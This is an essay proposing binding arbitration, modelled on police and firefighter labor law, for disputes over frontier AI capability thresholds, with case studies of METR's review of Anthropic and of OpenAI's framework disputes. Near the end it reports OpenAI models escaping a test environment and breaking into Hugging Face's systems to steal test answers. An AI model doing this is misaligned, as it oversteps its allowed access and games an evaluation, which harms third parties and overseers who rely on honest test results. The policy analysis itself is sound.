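# Compulsory arbitration as a way to settle disputes over dangerous-capability thresholds in frontier AI

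## What is compulsory arbitration after a deadlock, and what would it settle in AI?

In compulsory arbitration, a neutral arbitrator hears a dispute that two parties cannot settle themselves and issues a decision, called an award, that binds both of them whether or not they wanted the hearing. Its best-known use in the United States is in bargaining between cities and their police and firefighter unions. If talks over a new contract reach a deadlock, which labor lawyers also call an impasse, an arbitrator sets the terms the two sides could not agree on.

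A similar dispute has appeared in AI. The companies that build the most capable models have published capability thresholds, which are levels of ability in fields such as biological weapons and hacking at which they promise stronger safeguards. External evaluators, some private and some governmental, test the models or check the companies' own risk assessments. A company and an evaluator can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, and an arbitrator with binding power could settle the dispute.

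### Why police officers get an arbitrator and most workers do not

Most American unions and employers have no arbitrator to settle a deadlock. The National Labor Relations Act, the federal statute on private-sector unions, requires the two sides to bargain in good faith. But neither has to make concessions or reach agreement, according to *Employer/Union Rights and Obligations*, a guide from the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the act. If honest efforts fail, the employer may declare an impasse and put its last offer into effect. The workers may strike, a right the act protects (NLRB, *NLRA and the Right to Strike*), and the employer may lock them out. *Impasse Resolution in Public Sector Collective Bargaining* (Anderson, MacDonald and O'Reilly, 1977) describes these trials of strength as an accepted part of national labor policy, and adds that the threat of a stoppage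 often does more than the negotiators' arguments to produce a last-minute settlement.

Legislators treated government workers differently, assuming for decades that a strike against the public was intolerable. New York banned such strikes well before it recognized public employees' right to bargain. The state's Taylor Law of 1967 granted that right but kept the ban, with a penalty of two days' pay for each day on strike. Public employees in the state still struck 32 times in 1975. According to Anderson and colleagues, harsh penalties could prevent only some strikes, so legislators looked for what they called "finality", a step that would end a deadlocked negotiation, and binding arbitration provided it.

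States adopted compulsory arbitration mainly for police officers and firefighters. Gershenfeld, in *State and Local Government Experience*, dates the wave of state laws from 1968. States did not want to legalize strikes in public safety, but they feared that illegal ones would happen anyway. By 1983 about 20 states had compulsory arbitration laws in use, 13 of them mainly for police, firefighters or both. Professional opinion had reversed. Gershenfeld, himself an arbitrator, recalls that management, labor and neutrals had all agreed that an outsider should not dictate the terms of a contract. Courts had also struck down most of the earlier compulsory arbitration laws, which Kansas passed after the First World War and eleven states passed for essential services after the Second.

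The new laws replaced the strike with arbitration, which the subtitle of Anderson and Krause's *Interest Arbitration* (1987) calls "The Alternative to the Strike". Arbitration seems to have prevented strikes as intended, since Gershenfeld reports that most observers credited it with preventing police and fire strikes. But Coleman Young, then mayor of Detroit, complained that the awards had done more damage to the city's services than the strikes they were meant to prevent.

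Compulsory arbitration is far from universal, even among public employees. Pennsylvania lets most of its state and local workers strike instead. In the 1970s, New York gave school employees neither the right to strike nor arbitration. They could get a mediator and a published set of recommendations, but after that the dispute could end only when the two sides agreed.

### One procedure from start to finish

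New Jersey's current procedure for police and firefighters illustrates the steps. Suppose a town and its police union are negotiating a contract to replace one that is about to expire, and they cannot agree on pay. They can bring in a mediator, who tries to persuade them to settle but cannot impose terms. They can also go to fact-finding, in which a neutral third party publishes findings and recommendations that neither side has to accept.

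Once the old contract has expired, either side may petition the state's Public Employment Relations Commission for compulsory arbitration without the other side's consent. According to NJ PERC (2012), the commission's report on the law as revised in 2010, the petition ends any formal mediation or fact-finding still under way, and the commission has one business day to draw an arbitrator by lot from its panel. Panel members serve three-year terms, must know how local governments operate and budget, and take ethics training every year. The commission posts their names and past arbitration awards on a public page, State of New Jersey's *Police and Fire Interest Arbitration*.

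At the hearing, each side presents its evidence, most of it about money, such as what officers in neighboring towns earn, what the town can raise in taxes, and how prices have changed. The arbitrator has to apply the relevant factors from a list of nine in state law, and may not simply split the difference. The list includes the interests and welfare of the public, the pay of comparable employees, the officers' current overall compensation, the cost of living, and the financial impact on the town and its taxpayers. The arbitrator has to explain which factors were relevant and what the evidence on each showed.

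The award fixes the disputed terms of the new contract and is due within 90 days of the assignment. A side that objects has 14 days to appeal to the commission. The two sides share the arbitrator's fee of $1,000 a day, capped at $10,000. BillTrack50's *NJ S1412* (2026) summarizes a bill that would give the arbitrator 150 days, let the parties try to agree on an arbitrator before the commission draws one, and require them to exchange their experts' reports. The bill, which went to the state senate's budget committee in February 2026, suggests that at least some New Jersey legislators think 90 days is too short for a dispute about police pay.

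Pennsylvania's process is closer to mediation, as Franckiewicz (2009), an arbitrator, describes in *Interest Arbitration in Pennsylvania*. Under the state's 1968 law, an impasse exists automatically if police or firefighters and their employer have no written agreement 30 days after bargaining began. Each side names one member of a three-person panel, and a neutral member chairs it. The law sets no criteria for the decision and doesn't require the panel to give reasons. After the formal hearing, the panel meets in private. Franckiewicz says the chair, whom he calls "a mediator with a stick", then coaxes and presses the two partisan members toward terms they both think their clients can accept. Often the award has no other rationale than that both members found its terms acceptable.

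New Jersey and Pennsylvania both have compulsory arbitration, but a New Jersey arbitrator works more like a judge and a Pennsylvania chair more like a negotiator. Anyone applying "the labor model" to another field has to choose one of these approaches or something in between.

### What arbitrators decide, and how much freedom they have

The arbitration described so far is interest arbitration, in which the arbitrator sets the terms of a new agreement that the parties failed to reach. In rights arbitration, also called grievance arbitration, the arbitrator decides what an existing agreement means and whether someone broke it. If a police contract grants overtime pay after eight hours, a dispute over an officer's claim to overtime for a long training day is a rights dispute. If the union wants the next contract to grant overtime after seven hours, that is an interest dispute. American employers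 and unions accepted rights arbitration long ago, and the controversy has been about interest arbitration.

Interest arbitration has two main forms. In conventional arbitration, the arbitrator may choose any outcome. In final-offer arbitration, the arbitrator must choose one side's last offer unchanged.

A made-up wage dispute shows how conventional and final-offer arbitration differ. An officer earns $80,000. The city's last offer is a 2 percent raise, to $81,600, and the union's is 5 percent, to $84,000. The arbitrator thinks 3.2 percent would be right. In conventional arbitration, the arbitrator can award that raise, which brings the salary to $82,560. In final-offer arbitration, the arbitrator must choose $81,600 or $84,000. The city's offer is 1.2 percentage points from the arbitrator's figure and the union's is 1.8 points away, so the city wins and the officer gets $81,600. If the union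 had asked for 4 percent, or $83,200, its offer would have been only 0.8 points away and would have won. Each side therefore has a reason to moderate its last offer, and if both keep doing so, they may end up close enough to settle without the arbitrator.

In final-offer arbitration, the arbitrator may have to choose one side's whole package or may choose issue by issue, for example taking the city's figure on pay and the union's on holidays. Gershenfeld notes that, in theory, the whole-package rule pushes the parties harder toward settlement, but few states had adopted it by 1983. Slightly more than half of the states with arbitration laws still used conventional arbitration. New Jersey then let the parties choose among six forms, but its legislature abolished final-offer arbitration when it revised the law in 2010.

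### Capability thresholds and the people who test for them

In 2023 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy, a document in which a developer sets out in advance how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do about the results. Twelve companies had published one by the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and nine of those policies contained capability thresholds. To set each threshold, a developer starts with a threat model, a plausible account of how a person or the AI itself could cause a catastrophe, and then works out what a model would have to be able to do for that to happen.

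OpenAI's thresholds for biology and chemistry show how such definitions are worded. A model reaches the level called High if it can give a novice (anyone with basic relevant technical training) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what the novice could do using the tools available in 2021. It reaches the next level, Critical, if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis of a threat without human involvement.

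OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on September 1 that GPT-6 Astra met the company's Critical threshold, its upper level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had never placed a model at that level before. In the company's plain-language version, the model, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without someone guiding each step.

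The third common subject is the automation of AI research. Anthropic's threshold depends on whether AI has roughly doubled the rate of progress. Readers found the wording unclear, and the company added a clearer definition in April, as recorded in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). METR and Anthropic also later disagreed about how much AI was speeding up the company's work.

Most thresholds are written in words. Microsoft says in its policy that it prefers qualitative thresholds because they stay flexible while the science of risk assessment is immature. xAI and Magic, a smaller developer of coding models, rely much more on benchmark scores.

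The companies set these thresholds themselves, and so far the law has mostly required them to do so. California's Senate Bill 53, in the passage that METR reproduces, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they define and assess their thresholds. Developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier above what the model can do now.

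Once a model crosses a threshold, the developer must take specific measures. Under OpenAI's policy, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development, even if the company has no plan to release it. Other common measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies them has the model. By METR's count, nine of the twelve policies set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

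A developer that rates its own model as dangerous faces delays and annoyed users, as OpenAI did with Astra. On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that it could not rule out Critical ability, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments. It slowed the release and added restrictions, including stricter isolation of the model, encryption of its checkpoints (the copies that engineers save during training) and monitoring, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI released Astra on September 3 with strengthened protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). It also limited customers' access to the model's strongest cyber tools and warned that its safeguards could mistake legitimate activity for misuse and pause or stop tasks unrelated to security, according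 to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

External evaluators, such as the private organization METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute, help judge a model's risks. Some run their own tests on a model before or after release, while others assess whether the evidence supports the developer's risk assessment. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy provides for some of this second kind of work. AiNews' *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports, External Review* describes risk reports every three to six months and, under certain conditions, a review by outside experts. It also reports Anthropic's admission that it has become less certain about how to measure capability thresholds, especially in biology. These arrangements are voluntary, and the developer still makes the decision after receiving the evaluator's opinion.

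### The proposal

Adapted from labor law, the procedure would work roughly as follows. If a developer and an external evaluator have exchanged evidence about a model and still disagree about whether it has crossed a capability threshold, either has a statutory right to petition a public agency, which appoints an arbitrator. The arbitrator hears both sides, weighs the evidence under criteria in the statute, and issues an award by a fixed date. If the arbitrator finds that the model has crossed the threshold, the developer must apply the safeguards that go with it. Otherwise, the developer may proceed without them.

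Compulsory arbitration would change who prevails by default when a voluntary evaluator and a developer deadlock. At present, the developer acts on its own reading, much as a private employer may put its last offer into effect after an impasse. A private-sector union can respond with a strike, but an evaluator can only publish its disagreement, if its agreement with the developer allows that, or stop working with the company. State legislators gave police unions an arbitrator because they were denying them the right to strike and wanted the strikes to stop. An evaluator has no strike to give up, so the case for an arbitrator in AI would have to rest on something else, presumably the public's interest in a correct answer before a dangerous model is in wide use. A law requiring arbitration would also have to survive in court, since opponents of the labor laws have often argued that a legislature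 may not give an arbitrator this kind of power.

Nobody appears to have proposed compulsory arbitration for capability thresholds. The closest existing model is from JAMS, a private company that supplies arbitrators. JAMS's *Artificial Intelligence Disputes Clause and Rules* offers a clause that businesses can add to their contracts so that an arbitrator makes the final decision in a dispute and a court can enter judgment on the award. The rules cover disputes involving AI systems, and they apply because the parties agreed to them. A law that sent an unwilling developer to arbitration over the danger of its model is still hypothetical.

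## What does a real dispute over a threshold look like?

In 2026 Anthropic and METR disagreed over how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In August the company told the public in a risk report that it had not reached the threshold its policy sets for such a speed-up. In November METR, which had read a private version of the report, judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July 15. Within a week Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, though on different grounds.

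In other cases the evaluator agrees with the developer. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, with their safeguards off and nobody defending the network. The institute said this supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for the models.

### The threshold and its two conditions

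Developers and evaluators watch the automation of AI research because a model that helps build a better successor leaves the company with a stronger assistant for the next round of development, and each round could take less time than the last. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that the process could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI systems, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026).

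*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July, which sets a speed condition and a cause condition. The speed condition requires that Anthropic observe or expect overall progress in capabilities to run twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work. The cause condition requires that the automation of AI research be a plausible reason for the faster progress, as opposed to growth in computing power or other inputs. Cotra works at METR but wrote this for herself. She took no part in METR's assessment of Anthropic and did not see its unredacted evidence.

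Suppose a company's models gained 10 points a year on some index of ability during the best sustained stretch before AI helped much. The speed condition then requires 20 points a year. If the models are now gaining 20 points only because the company has bought far more computing power, it meets the speed condition but not the cause condition. If they are gaining 17 points but the company expects the next models to gain 20 because of AI's help, it meets both conditions, since an expectation is enough.

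METR calls this an early warning threshold. A company can cross it while its current models still pose little danger, so an evaluator can accept the company's conclusion about risk but reject its conclusion about the threshold, which is roughly what METR ended up doing.

### METR's review of the February report

METR and Anthropic had already had a milder version of the argument. In a risk report from February 2026, Anthropic said there was a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in some field. METR reviewed that part of the report in May and agreed with the conclusion, but thought Anthropic's evidence was not enough to establish it.

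Much of the criticism concerned an internal survey about how people at Anthropic used the model. METR objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. Its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". This would hardly matter in a large survey, but METR already thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

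METR also found that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might substantially speed up AI research before it could automate the research completely. The dispute later in the year was about this intermediate stage.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only Anthropic's evidence to rely on. It agreed because more evidence had accumulated since the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own test results and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. A lack of reports is fairly weak evidence, although people outside Anthropic had had some time to try the model by then.

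METR wrote two versions of its review, one for the report as first received and one for the changes it expected Anthropic to make. In the second, METR noted that Anthropic's case depended substantially on material the public could not see: its own tests of AI research ability, its monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the survey. METR had seen some of this material through other work with Anthropic. It did not examine whether Anthropic was right to withhold the material.

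An arbitrator would have had little to decide in May, because Anthropic and METR reached the same conclusion about the risk. METR wanted a better argument for that conclusion, and an award confirming it would not have addressed the survey.

### August: one report in two versions

Anthropic published its August *Risk Report* (2026) on the 14th, with a reworded threshold for automated AI research. The report covers events up to July 15, according to the blogger Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic disclosed that it had built two successors to Claude Mythos 5 and that its staff were heavily using the stronger one, which it called Model 2. By then, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

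In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and concluded that it had not met the threshold. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that the company was less sure of this than before because its best internal benchmarks could barely keep up with the models.

Model 2's results show how much an estimate of Anthropic's progress can depend on the measure used. Anthropic keeps its own version, known as AECI, of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine results from many benchmarks into one score. On AECI, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8 percent, against 50.3 percent for Mythos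 5 and 54.8 percent for the older Mythos Preview. By that test, Mythos 5 would even count as a small step backward. Mowshowitz guesses that the index understates Model 2's capabilities, perhaps because Anthropic built the model for internal work and did not give it as many general skills.

METR also read a private version of the August report, in which Anthropic was less definite. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

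If Anthropic's best estimate was below 2 and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, then "not yet by a factor of 2" was an honest statement of what it considered likelier. But 1.97 is only 1.5 percent below 2, and no measurement of research progress is nearly that precise. Someone who read only the public sentence could have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.6, and had no way to know that the company thought it might already be over the threshold.

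### What METR estimated in the fall

Besides reviewing Anthropic's text, METR studied the company's internal data and interviewed staff from August 12 to October 29, at Anthropic's invitation, to make its own estimate. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from training, figures on computing power, and forecasts for a future model, according to a METR passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The forecasts matter because an expected doubling counts toward the threshold as much as an observed one. METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

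The part of the estimate that outsiders can follow rests on AECI. METR compared how fast AECI scores rose before and after October 2025. In its main analysis, the later rate was about 1.9 times the earlier one, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In plainer terms, METR said Anthropic seemed to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the previous two.

Much of the case for a lasting change comes from models the public has never used. METR dated each one to the day it became available to most Anthropic employees. Mowshowitz notes that with only the released models, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. The unreleased models make that hard to argue. Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about its models' abilities and risks, had recently put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in one case and about 1.7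 in another. Adding the internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9.

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 leaves out much of the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score and takes the choice of models as given. METR also tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed. An index has to place easy and hard tasks on a single scale, and the test results alone do not determine how far apart the hardest ones should be. Stretching the top of the scale makes recent models appear to have leaped ahead, while compressing it makes the same results look like ordinary progress. Under the alternatives METR tried, most of which fit the data about equally well, the estimate ran from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, which is far past the threshold.

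The baseline is another weak point. Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which METR acknowledged could make the later increase look larger than it was. The policy calls for a comparison with the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. If that rate was 10 percent higher than the one METR used, an estimate of 1.9 would fall to about 1.7. Progress may also have been slower on messier work than on METR's benchmarks, which consist of well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade.

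METR based its overall judgment on more than the benchmarks. Most of the team concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The team said it would not have been surprised if the rate had been 1.3 times or 3 times the old one. According to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected much acceleration.

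### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

The cause condition was harder to check. METR said it could "confidently" rule out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not other causes. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that, with AI's help, people now tried far more of the experiments they used to skip because each idea took a day or two to implement. METR concluded that causes other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the increase, about 80 percent by METR's subjective estimate. Anthropic's staff had not agreed on AI's share.

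In informal emoji polls on the company's Slack, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra shows how this figure and a twofold overall speed-up could both be right, although they look inconsistent at face value.

Cotra starts from the two sources of progress in AI capabilities, better methods and more computing power. If each contributed half of past progress and computing power keeps growing at its old pace, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. Computing power would then contribute 0.5 times the old overall rate, and methods 1.5 times. She considers a figure of roughly 2.5 to 3 reasonable, and widens it to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

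Finding better methods in turn takes researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. In the simple economic model Cotra uses, the two matter equally, and multiplying the productivity of labor alone by some factor speeds up discovery by only the square root of that factor. To find methods 2 to 3 times as fast, researchers would have to become 4 to 9 times as productive. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months they would have to be even more productive, perhaps by a factor of 10.

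That is close to what the staff reported, although Cotra calls her figure very uncertain. The calculation also assumes the doubling. It resolves an apparent contradiction between the poll and METR's estimate, but it doesn't show whether progress really doubled or whether AI was the reason.

### What Anthropic removed

METR published its findings on November 5. Its agreement with Anthropic let the company redact any non-public information, and let METR say when the company had done so and whether a finding depended on what was missing. METR reports at the start of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its broadest conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence it found most informative for them. Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might help its competitors move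 faster. METR made a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that some of the gaps were hard even to describe without revealing what they had contained.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, replied on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He thought that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much. According to Brinsa, he also conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and noted that readers had to depend on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

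Anthropic's reason could be sincere. If the threshold exists because faster AI research is dangerous, publishing instructions for speeding it up would undermine the policy. But the reason also suits a company with competitors, and an outsider cannot tell whether safety or competition motivated the omission without reading the missing passages.

Publishing the redacted evidence might not have ended the argument either. According to METR, much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were significantly uncertain about it. An arbitrator given every document would have faced the same difficulty, with less experience of the material than either side.

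### Where they agreed and where they differed

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on the same day as the assessment and dealt with the August report. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models that existed on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. It also said that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration then under way, as Chan and Huamani reported.

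So the organizations agreed about the danger, which is presumably what most outsiders care about. They also agreed that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster and that nobody could say precisely by how much. Their disagreement over the threshold was narrower than their public statements suggest. Anthropic had said publicly that it was below the line, but in private it had put its best estimate just under 2 and allowed that the true figure might be higher. METR called it "plausible" that the threshold had been crossed, the same word Anthropic had used in private.

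The remaining disagreement was mostly about candor. METR thought that Anthropic had given the public a more reassuring account than its own figures supported. An arbitrator who could only rule on whether the threshold had been crossed could not have addressed that complaint. The ruling would also have depended on whether the speed-up was slightly above or slightly below 2. Both sides put it near 2, but the evidence was consistent with anything from 1.1 to 2.9.

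The arbitrator's ruling would still have mattered, because METR's review did not settle the question for everyone. Cotra read the policy and her colleagues' October assessment and concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. She was writing about a date later than July 15. By then the models had improved and METR's estimate covered more of them. So it is consistent to think that Anthropic was right in August but wrong to wait until November.

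### Who had the last word

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it discussed the threshold again in its filings with the US securities regulator. In the first days of November it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published, it said in an amended filing that it had done so. The company based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

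The policy allows this because an expected doubling satisfies the speed condition. Relying on an expected doubling also let Anthropic accept the threshold without accepting METR's reading of the evidence. Anthropic said its existing models were not the reason it accepted the threshold, and it did not have to withdraw what it had said in August. The filing and METR's review therefore do not contradict each other, and they do not settle what had happened by July 15.

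METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions, and could publish a disagreement that Anthropic would probably have preferred to avoid in the month of its share sale. Its findings may have hastened the amended filing, though Anthropic had already said the threshold was close. But METR could not declare the threshold met. Anthropic wrote the threshold, chose which evidence the public could see, and decided when and on what grounds the threshold had been crossed.

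## Is the disagreement about terms, wording or facts?

An arbitrator between Anthropic and METR would first have had to work out whether they disagreed about terms, wording or facts. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a doubling of the pace of progress. If people disagree about whether the line should be at double the old pace or one and a half times it, the dispute is over terms. If they accept "double" but disagree about what has to double, it is over wording. If they agree on both but disagree about whether the doubling has happened, it is over facts.

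In labor relations, interest arbitration settles disputes over terms, and rights arbitration settles disputes over wording. Questions of fact, such as how long an officer spent at a training day, also come up in rights arbitration, and the arbitrator decides them from the evidence.

States created compulsory arbitration to settle disputes over terms when negotiations reach an impasse. Most threshold disputes that have become public look more like disputes over wording or facts.

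### Anthropic redraws its threshold

In February 2026 Anthropic's policy described the threshold as AI that would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) explained that this could mean doubling either overall progress in AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. In April it chose the first meaning.

The two readings set the threshold at very different levels. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 81 times. Suppose instead that researchers become twice as productive, and make the generous assumption that algorithms therefore improve twice as fast. Algorithms then become 9 times as efficient in a year while computing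 power still grows 3 times, so the combined gain is 27 times, equal to only a year and a half of normal progress.

The April change could be read as a clarification, but the July 8 change decided a case that the old text had left open. Suppose progress would have slowed from 10 points a year to 5 without AI, and AI's help keeps it at 10. AI has then doubled the pace, yet the models are improving no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because whatever was slowing progress might keep offsetting AI's help. The company wanted the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and admitted that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

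No test could show whether that decision was right. Counting the hidden doubling would give an earlier warning but more false alarms, and people can reasonably disagree about how to balance the two. Under the policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer propose such changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company. Outside evaluators have no vote. The July revision took effect a week before the assessment date used in the August risk report, so METR assessed Anthropic against a threshold that Anthropic had just changed. The timing isn't necessarily suspicious, since the company said the question had come up in discussion.

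Outsiders have asked for different terms. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card on AI companies, urged Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. Mowshowitz worried that the company's new threshold for novel biological weapons covers only one route to danger, AI substituting for scarce human experts.

### What did OpenAI's framework require?

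OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing it without safeguards that the company's own framework required. That would also violate California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

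The Midas Project and OpenAI disagreed about how to read two columns of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For a model with High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment, meaning a model that acts against its developer's intentions, "for large-scale internal deployment". It does not mention autonomy. According to the risks column beside it, a model able to get around OpenAI's controls could be dangerous "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The Midas Project applied the safeguards column as written. OpenAI read the two columns together and concluded that a model without long-range autonomy did not need the protection.

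In a note in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), released with the model, OpenAI calls its own wording "ambiguous" and gives its "intended meaning". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

The Midas Project's reading fits the text better, because the drafters wrote one condition into the safeguards column, large-scale internal use, and could have added autonomy if they had wanted it there. OpenAI's reading is understandable, since a safeguard normally addresses the risk listed beside it. The Midas Project's reading would also have put OpenAI in a difficult position, because the company acknowledged in the system card that its monitoring of internal use was not yet adequate for a formal safeguards report.

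The dispute was about facts as well as wording. Even on OpenAI's reading, the model had to lack long-range autonomy. OpenAI said the model had not shown any, but also said that it had no robust tests for such autonomy and had relied on its own experts' judgment and on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks.

California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53, would not confirm or deny an investigation. Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, notes that no independent body can resolve such a dispute before a model ships.

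### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

METR's disagreement with Anthropic in the spring was mostly about facts. Anthropic wanted to show that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold then in force because it could not do the job of an entry-level researcher. The model had scored too well on most of the company's automated tests for them to be much use, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace such a researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

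METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest answer available in the survey was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. An employee who thought the chance was 45 percent would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 1 percent, so even 16 identical answers could not have shown that the chance was very low. Five employees had at first chosen something other than "unlikely". Anthropic followed up with those five, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR thought that questioning only the people who had given worrying answers could bias the result, though it had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard.

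Some disputes involve both wording and facts. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026) quotes several critics who thought the models had reached Critical, OpenAI's highest level. One of them, the founder of the Midas Project, said a plain reading supported this but the wording left room for dispute. One route to Critical requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face qualified. OpenAI said in August that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models, as High. An arbitrator would have had to decide what "all severity levels" means and then establish what the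 models had done.

### Why a bargaining deadlock suits disputes over terms

In 1999, a Pennsylvania court explained why setting contract terms differs from finding facts. A police union had lost parts of an interest arbitration over a contract for Philadelphia sheriff's employees, and it asked the court to strike six provisions for lack of evidence. Leadbetter (1999), writing for the court in *Fraternal Order of Police, Lodge No. 5 v. City of Philadelphia*, refused. In rights arbitration, she wrote, the arbitrator mostly finds facts, and a court can check those findings against the evidence and the contract. An interest arbitrator makes a new contract by "compromising the competing interests and desires of opposing parties". She could not see how a court would measure the evidence for a clause that one side wanted and the other resisted.

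The same reasoning applies to where a threshold should be set. Evidence helps, but the answer also depends on how much risk to accept and how much delay to impose. If a developer wants the threshold at twice the old pace and an evaluator wants it at 1.5 times, they can bargain, and an arbitrator could reasonably choose 1.75.

The parties can't bargain over facts as they can over terms. A union can reasonably lower its pay demand from 5 percent to 4, but an evaluator shouldn't drop a finding in return for better access to data. An arbitrator also gets no closer to the truth by choosing a point between the two sides' accounts of what a model can do. The natural way to settle a factual dispute is to have a competent person examine the evidence, perhaps a specialist with the power to give a binding answer.

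Rights arbitration is a better match for disputes over wording. But American unions and employers normally agree to it in their contracts, and the arbitrator interprets a text that both sides accepted. A developer writes its own threshold and can change it without anyone else's agreement. If an arbitrator had ruled against OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, the company could have put its intended meaning into the next version of its framework, as it had already said it would. A city that loses a dispute over overtime has to wait until the next contract to bargain for a change. Mowshowitz thinks AI companies should honor a threshold even if a model that technically crosses it seems harmless, because that is the purpose of a commitment, but he expects them to modify the threshold or find some other way around it.

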